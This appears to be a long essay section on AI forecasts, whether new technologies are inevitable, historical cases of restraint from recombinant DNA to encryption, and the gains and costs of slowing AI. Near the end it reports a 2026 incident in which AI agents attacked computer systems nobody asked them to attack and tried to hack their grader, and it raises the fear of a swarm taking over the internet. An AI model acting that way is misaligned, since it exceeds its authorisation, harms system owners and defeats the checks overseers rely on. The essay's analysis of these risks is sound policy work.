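The group's dates have moved a lot within a year. At the end of 2025 it expected superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even under its fastest assumptions, their model then gave less than a 4 percent chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's figures. They have not settled on why the model missed it. Because it failed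 so recently, the model deserves limited trust, even after they adjust it to fit the new data.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend trends from the same short period at one company. If the speed-up came largely from tasks that are easy to check, it may not carry over to choosing research directions, which Anthropic says its models still do worst. But the group's latest large error was to expect too little progress, so its record is a reason for wide uncertainty about the date, not for assuming a later one.

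### Whether AI progress will slow by itself

In older industries, and apparently in software too, each further percentage gain has taken more research effort than the last. An AI company that stopped adding staff and chips would therefore probably see progress slow, unless AI labour supplied the extra research effort.

But companies are not freezing them, and a fast enough increase in effort can outweigh even steeply falling research productivity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a case where effective research effort across the whole economy grows about fivefold a year for a decade, while ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimate. Technology still advances as much in that decade as it would in 300 years at the usual pace. λ + φ is far below 1 in this case, so very fast progress doesn't require a self-sustaining acceleration.

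The burden of knowledge is the weakest reason to expect a slowdown in AI, since it comes from limits on human learning that AI largely avoids because trained models can be copied. The exhaustion of easy discoveries is a better reason, because it would also affect machines. The strongest reasons are that chip capacity can't triple every year indefinitely and that investors won't pay for ever larger experiments unless revenue keeps up. METR saw no sign that any such limit would stop progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. AI progress will probably slow at some point, but nothing in the history of research productivity suggests that this will happen before AI can do most of the research.

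## The argument that new technologies are inevitable

If AI is unlikely to slow by itself in time, anyone who wants it to slow has to do something about it. Many people think this is impossible for any powerful technology. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. If a technology is feasible and useful, somebody will want to build it.
2. Several groups can work out how to build it without each other's help.
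3. Nobody can restrain all of those groups.
4. So somebody will build it, and a group that holds back only changes who does.

The argument's premises imply only that the technology will arrive at some point, without establishing when. They therefore don't show that delay is impossible or pointless, though people often use the argument that way.

### Three versions of the claim

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In the extreme form, human choices make no difference. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a more moderate form based on military and economic competition. States and companies can choose their tools, but those that choose less effective ones tend to lose wars or customers, so the effective tools spread. People could then have a lot of choice about technology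 over a decade but very little over several centuries.

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the idea a more exact form, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ...".

Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, rather than particular machines, and people may have a capability without using it. He accepts that funding one line of research rather than another can bring some capabilities sooner, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive anyway, because better instruments and understanding eventually make them achievable with very little effort. He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or people might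 never develop one that was within their reach, which is what supporters of a permanent ban hope for.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much stronger, accelerationist version of the argument. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose now, and conclude that people should hasten full automation because it is both unavoidable and good. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

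Luke Drago, a co-founder of another AI company, objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody needs to work for something inevitable. This objection isn't quite fair, since a person can be sure that something will happen and still want it sooner. But Barnett and colleagues can only speed up automation if its date isn't fixed, and then other people can also delay it.

### What simultaneous discovery shows

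Several groups have often reached the same technology independently. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each took a telephone design to the US patent office. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such cases and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions exist. As Kelly (2010) recounts, they found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 cases by 1961, and argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

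Lists of examples don't show how often this happens, but Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that do. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said somebody had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, more than one team was working on 2.9 percent of proteins. Of some 6.3 million American patents, only about 0.02 percent required the patent office to rule on competing claims to the same invention.

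Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of making the discovery each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. But important ideas attract more people. Clancy illustrates this with a hypothetical 10 percent chance each year, which would leave only 12 percent of ideas undiscovered after 20 years.

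Major inventions do seem to have had more rivals. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 historic inventions from between 1800 and 1970. He found that 105 had more than one plausible attempt, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. Some of these cases required judgement. He counted workable descriptions that nobody had built, such as a 1926 patent for a transistor, and it was often hard to tell whether one inventor had copied another.

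The premise holds up fairly well for the important technologies that people argue about. But rival inventors can depend on the same conditions. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan could each have made a light bulb without the other, but both needed electricity, investors and customers. Their rivalry suggests that removing one inventor would not have stopped the light bulb. It doesn't show whether a law or a shortage that affected every inventor at once would have stopped it.

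Research does respond to conditions that scientists share. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side. According to a study Clancy describes, the topics of the two sides' papers then drifted further apart each year until the war ended.

### Useful inventions that nobody made for centuries

For about five thousand years, weavers passed the thread across the loom by hand. In 1733 John Kay introduced the flying shuttle, which shoots the thread across when the weaver pulls a cord. The historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier that would have prevented its earlier invention, according to a Roots of Progress summary of his essay. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

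These cases show that a technology can be feasible and useful without anybody building it, but they may be unusual. Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate how early a wide range of inventions could have appeared. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much sooner. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light, powerful engine, so the earliest feasible date was the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete were among the few that came much later than they could have.

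Potter's two studies include only inventions that somebody eventually made. They can show how long people waited for those inventions, but not how many other useful ones nobody ever made.

Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, money and standing armies much like their own. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. They had built wide paved roads and could have pushed wheelbarrows, so the usual explanation, that they had no animals to pull carts, seems incomplete. Separate societies seem to develop many of the same technologies, but a society can go without an obviously useful one for a very long time.

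Most delays in invention have ordinary causes. Crawford (2022) argues that an invention has to be technically possible and have a market, and that somebody must then have the idea, find the money and work through the failures. He thinks this normally took several decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He concludes that late inventions shouldn't puzzle us, but his argument also weakens the claim that people can't affect when inventions arrive. The wait depends partly on research funding, the size of the market and what society disapproves of, and governments can change at least the first two.

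### Whether anyone can restrain every group

The more groups that could build a technology, the harder it is to keep all of them from building it. Suppose ten groups could build it, and each has a 90 percent chance of choosing not to for the next decade. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them builds it is 35 percent. With two groups, it is 81 percent. A law or treaty can improve these odds because the groups no longer decide independently.

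Governments often restrain whole industries. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a halt to advanced AI, lists American limits on drugs, housing and nuclear power, and notes that every state licenses hairdressers. It says many of these rules do more harm than good, so the examples aren't just rules its writers favor. But most of these are rules that one country applies to its own people, so they don't show that rival countries can restrain each other.

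Barnett and colleagues cite failed attempts to restrict technologies. Catholic monarchs could not contain the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and the United States gave up its attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In all three cases, the technology already existed and the authorities were trying to stop it from spreading. Spread is usually harder to stop than invention, so these failures are weaker evidence about technologies that nobody has built yet.

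The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit adds that humanity's ability to coordinate can change. People may get better at it, so past failures don't prove that later attempts will fail. He is right, but this helps only if coordination improves before the technology arrives.

### Arriving eventually and arriving soon

Even if all the premises are true, people may still be able to choose when a technology arrives. Suppose that each year, until the technology is built, there is a fixed chance that somebody builds it. The table shows what happens if restraint lowers that chance, but never to zero.

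| Chance of arrival each year | Average wait | Arrived within 10 years | Arrived within 50 years | Arrived eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 years | 65 percent | 99 percent | Certain |
| 5 percent | 20 years | 40 percent | 92 percent | Certain |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 10 percent | 39 percent | Certain |

The last column is the same in every row, so we can't tell which row we are in from knowing that a technology will eventually arrive. A group that drops out can also delay the technology, not just change who builds it, if the others don't speed up to compensate.

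A delay can matter a great deal even if the final set of technologies is the same. Surgeons would have adopted anaesthesia eventually, but that didn't help the patients they operated on before then. Delay can also be useful. If a dangerous technology is ten years away and the protection against it is fifteen years away, people will be exposed for five years. Delaying the dangerous technology by five years removes that exposure, if the protection isn't delayed too. Bostrom likewise says that even if people eventually reach every capability, the results may depend on the order in which they develop the technologies and on their laws and institutions at the time.

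The slogan that nobody can stop progress is ambiguous. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, distinguishes between preventing things from getting better and preventing people from acquiring a particular technology. People have been able to prevent things from getting better since at least the wars and collapses of the Bronze Age. On blocking a particular technology, she asks whether anyone really believes that drug regulators don't slow down the pharmaceutical industry. Even if nobody can halt a technology completely, she argues, slowing it a lot would usually be enough.

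Calling every new technology "progress" also assumes that it makes life better, which is often what people are arguing about. Bostrom avoids the word for this reason and writes "technological development" instead.

### Abandoned technologies that once seemed inevitable

Barnett and colleagues make their strongest claim about technologies that give their users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They accept that governments can block a technology such as nuclear power when coal or gas does the same job. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up must not have offered a decisive advantage.

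One way around the problem is to ask what people thought before they knew the outcome. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, does this in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists technologies that states delayed or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to weather weapons, and says many people at the time thought their development was inevitable. If so, a widespread feeling that a technology is inevitable is poor evidence that it will be developed.

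Maas thinks we underestimate how often states have abandoned technologies, because the plans they dropped get less attention than the weapons they built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Sometimes they are right. Maas acknowledges that some states gave up because they thought a project was unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Those cases don't count against the inevitability argument, which covers only feasible and useful technologies. In a few other cases, the reasons seem to have included treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk.

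Defenders of the argument can still reply that an abandoned technology may only be delayed. Barnett and colleagues say this about human cloning, which has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades to give any country an advantage. No historical record, however long, can rule this out, because someone could still build the technology later. But anyone who makes this reply has accepted that people can delay a technology for decades.

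Restrictions on a technology are hard to maintain because technologies usually get cheaper to develop. If a project costs $10 billion today and the cost halves every two years, it will cost about $10 million in 20 years. A restriction that at first had to cover a few governments and very large companies would then have to cover thousands of smaller organisations. It would last longer if it also slowed the research and manufacturing that make the project cheaper.

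## Technologies that were stopped or delayed

Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists technologies that were restricted or delayed for very different reasons. The Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms in Japan for 250 years. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. France abandoned hovertrains because officials had conflicts of interest. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

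AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that COVID-19 challenge trials would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion. But society would have received most of that value, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by finishing sooner. It calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong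 resistance to temptation.

Both collections start from cases that somebody remembered or thought promising, so they can't show how often restraint works. Thirty successes would be impressive out of 40 attempts, but not out of 4,000. The collections also miss abandoned plans that left no public record, which adds to the undercounting that Maas suspects.

Some projects on Maas's list had become redundant. In Project West Ford, for example, the United States put copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the same job better. A feature that all the successes share may be just as common among the failures, so the failures need equal attention.

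### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to warn him about putting such genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed the work. By 1973 other scientists had put antibiotic-resistance genes into gut bacteria, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind until they had assessed the risks.

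The request to pause certain recombinant DNA experiments had no legal force, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. The rules required stricter precautions for riskier experiments, ranging from standard laboratory practice for ordinary ones to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out for the most dangerous. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

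NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money, which was the main check. Even so, in 1977 a group in San Francisco working on the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified.

The pause delayed recombinant DNA research only briefly, though Fredrickson describes another five years of angry political conflict. The danger turned out to be minimal. Berg and Singer (1995), who had helped to organise the Asilomar conference, reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had since done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Most of those experiments were no longer regulated. Michigan Public (2025) reported at the conference's 50th anniversary that people now invoke Asilomar for all sorts of purposes. It is good evidence that scientists can stop, set rules and start again, but they gave up very little. Stanford applied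 for a patent on the technique during the moratorium.

### Nuclear power

The first reactor that an American utility ordered after 1978 didn't start up until 2023. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, which AI Impacts says made plants ten times as expensive to build, though no law had banned reactors. Other countries went further. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, to close its plants, and it shut the last one in 2023.

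Governments could enforce these decisions easily, because nobody can build a power station in secret. Regulators also had little reason to be lenient. AI Impacts points out that they are blamed for approving something that goes wrong, but get little credit when an approval goes well and little blame for rejecting something good.

Limiting the deployment of nuclear power also slowed its development. At first, the cost of a plant fell by a steady percentage each time total nuclear capacity doubled. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, for example, three doublings cut them by almost half. From about 1970, opposition and regulation led utilities to build fewer plants and engineers to try fewer new designs, so they learned more slowly how to build cheaply and safely. High costs then gave utilities another reason not to build.

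In two accounts, AI Impacts estimates that some countries that held back nuclear power lost between $1 billion and tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives to air pollution from coal. The restraint was never global, as France and China kept building reactors. This history shows that countries can give up a valuable technology for decades when they have another source of electricity, and that they can do so for poor reasons.

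### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Maas says that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check what happens to their nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make these are expensive and fairly hard to hide. Even so, Iraq concealed much of its programme until after its defeat in 1991. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

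States have given up nuclear weapons, or chosen not to build them, for several reasons. Sweden ended its weapons programme in the late 1960s because the public had turned against it and a small arsenal seemed to offer little protection for its cost. Germany and Japan rely on American protection instead. Kazakhstan had given up the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union by 1995, with American money and technical help. These countries now depend on others for their security. Efforts to keep the number of nuclear states low have also at times involved force, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

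*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) notes that the United States had already used two atomic bombs when governments decided in January 1946 to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has greatly slowed the spread of a weapon of enormous military value, but it came too late to prevent the weapon's invention.

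### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to stop by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

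Members of the Montreal Protocol report what ozone-depleting chemicals they produce and trade, may not trade in them with non-members, and pay into a fund that helps poorer countries switch to substitutes. Scientists can also check whether emissions are falling by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a government crackdown.

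American officials expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. They estimated that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits partly because it expected to sell the replacements. The protocol therefore shows how to organise and check a worldwide ban, but not how to persuade countries to make a large sacrifice.

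### Heritable human gene editing

Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists opposed even considering changes to the genes people pass on to their children unless the changes were completely safe and clearly useful as treatment. Such changes were barely possible then, but the gene-editing tool CRISPR made them practical in the 2010s. An international summit of scientists declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled, and by 2020 about 75 countries prohibited this use. Laboratory research on embryos continued.

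The main checks on editing the genes of human embryos are national laws and hospital ethics committees, and they failed to stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The restraint on embryo editing has otherwise largely held, but it has required little sacrifice so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The temptation to edit may be growing, since several American start-ups began raising money for it in 2025.

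### Mirror life

Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" molecules and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, might fail to recognise it. In the worst case it could spread around the world, causing deadly infections in people, animals and crops. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, acknowledges that nobody could confirm some of these risks without creating a mirror bacterium.

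In December 2024, 38 scientists published an analysis of the danger of mirror organisms and urged that nobody create them. Several had previously worked towards creating them. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a government grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. By October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers still trying to create a mirror organism. They thought doing so would probably take more than ten years, though $500 million to $1 billion of investment might shorten that.

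In February 2026, American and Chinese non-governmental groups issued a joint statement saying that mirror organisms "should never be created" (NTI, 2026). A UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports, and several American funders refuse to fund such work. The United States barred federal funding for it in July 2026. But no binding global ban exists, and The Straits Times notes that many of the funding rules don't cover privately funded research.

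Scientists haven't agreed on where mirror-life research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some scientists would forbid building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Researchers would give up little for now by not building one, because chemists can make the useful molecules without living cells.

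It is too early to call this a success, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet and the restraint is untested. But scientists acted before any company or army had a stake in the technology, a chance nuclear negotiators never had.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed such weapons while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine maker. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom used new genetic techniques to make germs resistant to antibiotics.

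The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but didn't learn the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

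The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made them seem unnecessary, so it gave up little by keeping to the Biological Weapons Convention. For other countries, the main harm was false confidence. AI Impacts calls the Soviet programme the best example of a government secretly doing something widely considered unethical. The ban kept some force, since no country openly has a biological weapons programme today, but a ban that nobody can verify gives little protection against a government that badly wants to break it.

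### American limits on strong encryption

In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally allowed companies to export encryption software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found the key to one encrypted message in eight days using idle computers.

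In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority obtain the key from two government agencies. Few people bought it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and still encrypt their calls.

The US government could not enforce its limits on exporting encryption once a program was public. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and users soon copied it abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years without bringing charges. His publisher also printed the code as a book, which people could legally export, and readers could scan the code and run it. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the limits.

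The export controls delayed the adoption of strong encryption for several years, because large companies obeyed them and sold weaker versions abroad. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

### Conditions for successful restraint

The table compares the eight cases on six features that might explain the results.

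| Case | Who could do it | Profit forgone | Military value | Visibility | Substitutes | Agreement about harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Little | Little | Low | Safer experiments | Disputed | Paused, then resumed |
| Nuclear power | Utilities | High | Little | High | Coal and gas | Disputed | Stopped in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Little | Very high | Medium | Alliances | Strong | Spread slowed |
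| CFCs | Chemical companies | Moderate | Little | High | New chemicals | Strong by the late 1980s | Phased out |
| Heritable gene editing | Many clinics | Little so far | Little | Low | Embryo testing | Fairly strong | Mostly held |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Little | Little | Low | Chemical synthesis | Strong | Not yet tested |
| Soviet biological weapons | One state | None | High, in Soviet eyes | Very low | Nuclear weapons | Strong in public | Failed |
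| Strong encryption | Any good programmer | High | High | Very low | None | Disputed | Failed |

No single feature separates the successes from the failures. Dozens of states refrained from building nuclear weapons, but one determined state was enough to undermine the biological weapons treaty. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium even though they disagreed about the danger.

A combination of two features fits better. Restraint failed when people had much to gain by breaking it and could easily hide what they were doing. It mostly held when either condition was missing. This pattern is a reasonable guess, because it rests on only eight cases whose outcomes were already known.

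Mint gives a stricter list for mirror life. It says the moratorium held because scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the research community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. It adds that somebody might still be trying if any of the five had been missing. All five may have been necessary for mirror life, but they aren't necessary for restraint in general. Companies had invested heavily in CFCs before countries agreed to phase them out, and the United States and the Soviet Union had staked a great deal on nuclear weapons before they worked together to limit their spread.

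Maas identifies some features of technologies that states gave up on their own. Often, development was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, one institution controlled the work, or the public disliked the technology. Informal taboos can weaken suddenly. AI Impacts reports that after a prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of geoengineering papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

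### How AI compares

AI shares some features with the technologies that people managed to restrain, but more with those they didn't.

| Feature | AI today | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few can train frontier models, but many can run or adapt released ones | Mixed |
| Profit forgone | Very high | Against |
| Military value | High | Against |
| Visibility | Large data centres are easy to see, but what they compute is not | Mixed |
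| Substitutes | Existing and specialised models can do part of the work | Mostly against |
| Agreement about harm | Experts disagree about how large and how likely it is | Against |
| Ease of copying | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it almost for free | Against |
| Scarce inputs | Training needs advanced chips from a few suppliers | For |

Supporters of restraint stress the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. It argues that a ban on developing more advanced AI could be just as narrow, because few people own large numbers of top AI chips, existing chatbots could stay in use, and governments could exempt medical AI if they supervised it.

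Sceptics reply that AI is much more tempting. Mint argues that AI fails all five of its conditions, because companies have invested enormous sums, the United States and China have made AI part of their national strategies, and most developers believe they can control the risks. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay that expects regulation could stall AI as it did nuclear power, argues that politicians will find AI harder to give up than reactors, because a company can train and release a model within a year and may recover its costs a few years later, while reactors take much longer to pay off. AI does not strongly show any of the features that Maas associates with states holding back on their own. In particular, developers can sell each new model along the way.

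According to the supplement, people who make these objections haven't accepted how dangerous superintelligence would be. If it would kill everyone, including the people who built it, it has no commercial or military value and the temptation to build it disappears. Nuclear weapons were different, because states wanted those so they could threaten enemies. But this argument would deter leaders only if they came to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, and much of the dispute is about whether it would. Weaker systems would remain valuable in any case, and developers might not know in advance which system would be too dangerous.

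When the incentive to continue stays strong, history suggests that restraint depends on how easily developers can hide their work. Training a frontier model is a little like enriching uranium, because it takes scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and large buildings. Inspectors could find the buildings, though AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Stopping the spread of a model that has already leaked or been released is more like stopping the spread of the encryption program PGP. These precedents suggest that controls on training are more likely to work than controls on copying.

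Even controls on training would probably weaken with time. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then three years from now a developer could match a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today using about 460 chips, which would be much easier to hide. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concludes that export controls can delay AI's spread but may not contain it permanently.

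Partial restrictions might also be less useful for AI than for nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power probably think two plants are about twice as bad as one, so stopping half of them would still achieve a lot. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even a restriction as effective as the one on nuclear weapons, which nine states have acquired, would not be enough.

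## What slowing AI would gain and cost

Delaying AI makes it safer only if people use the time well. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of advanced AI. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worried in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

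The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder would use the time gained by slowing AI development for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and more careful operations.

Companies can't speed up all of this work by spending more. It takes six months to find out how a model behaves over six months of use. A company that wants to stop spies from copying its models may have to rebuild its computer systems and vet its staff. Governments are usually slower still. For example, 13 years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol.

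AI could do some of the safety research, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, so a month of research may produce much more than it does now. However, faster research would not speed up legislation.

### State risk and step risk

Waiting also has dangers. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in some situation, so it adds up month by month. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and people face it only once, however long they wait beforehand. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) as an example of step risk. Existing AI models carry a state risk too, since criminals get another chance to misuse them each month.

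Delay adds to the state risk, but it lowers the step risk if safety research continues. Suppose the next big advance in AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if developers made it today. The table shows what happens if they wait a year. It adds the two risks, which slightly overstates the totals.

| State risk per month | Monthly fall in step risk | State risk over the year | Step risk after the year | Total |
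|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 1.2 percent | 5.4 percent | 6.6 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 1.2 percent | 9.4 percent | 10.6 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent | 5.4 percent | 17.4 percent |

The delay lowers total risk only in the first row. In the second, safety research is too slow to offset the risk of waiting, and in the third, the present situation is too dangerous to prolong.

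Another month of waiting is worthwhile if it removes more step risk than it adds state risk. In the first row, the first month removes half a percentage point of step risk and adds a tenth of a point of state risk. Later months remove less because less step risk is left, and after about 32 months waiting no longer helps. By then, total risk has fallen to 5.1 percent.

Slowing down without doing more safety research makes matters worse, because people take the same steps but spend longer exposed to risk between them. The rate of safety progress is therefore the most important number in the calculation, but Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

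### How much time is needed

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. In December 2026 Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years. His group doesn't think developers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

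The two sides may disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable. If safety research cuts the step risk by 5 percent a month, the risk halves in just over a year but takes seven and a half years to fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. At that rate, two years could greatly reduce the risk without making it very small. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that this is probably possible without international coordination. So the two sides also seem to disagree about how hard alignment is.

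The measures now under discussion would gain much less time than either Amodei or Lifland wants. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He expects Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

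### Lives, leads and the overhang

The most direct harm from delaying AI is that people would die of diseases it would have helped to cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. AI won't prevent all of these deaths, but if it eventually prevented a tenth of them, a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. The number would be lower if researchers could keep developing medicines with existing models. People in poor countries would also wait longer for any increase in income that AI brings.

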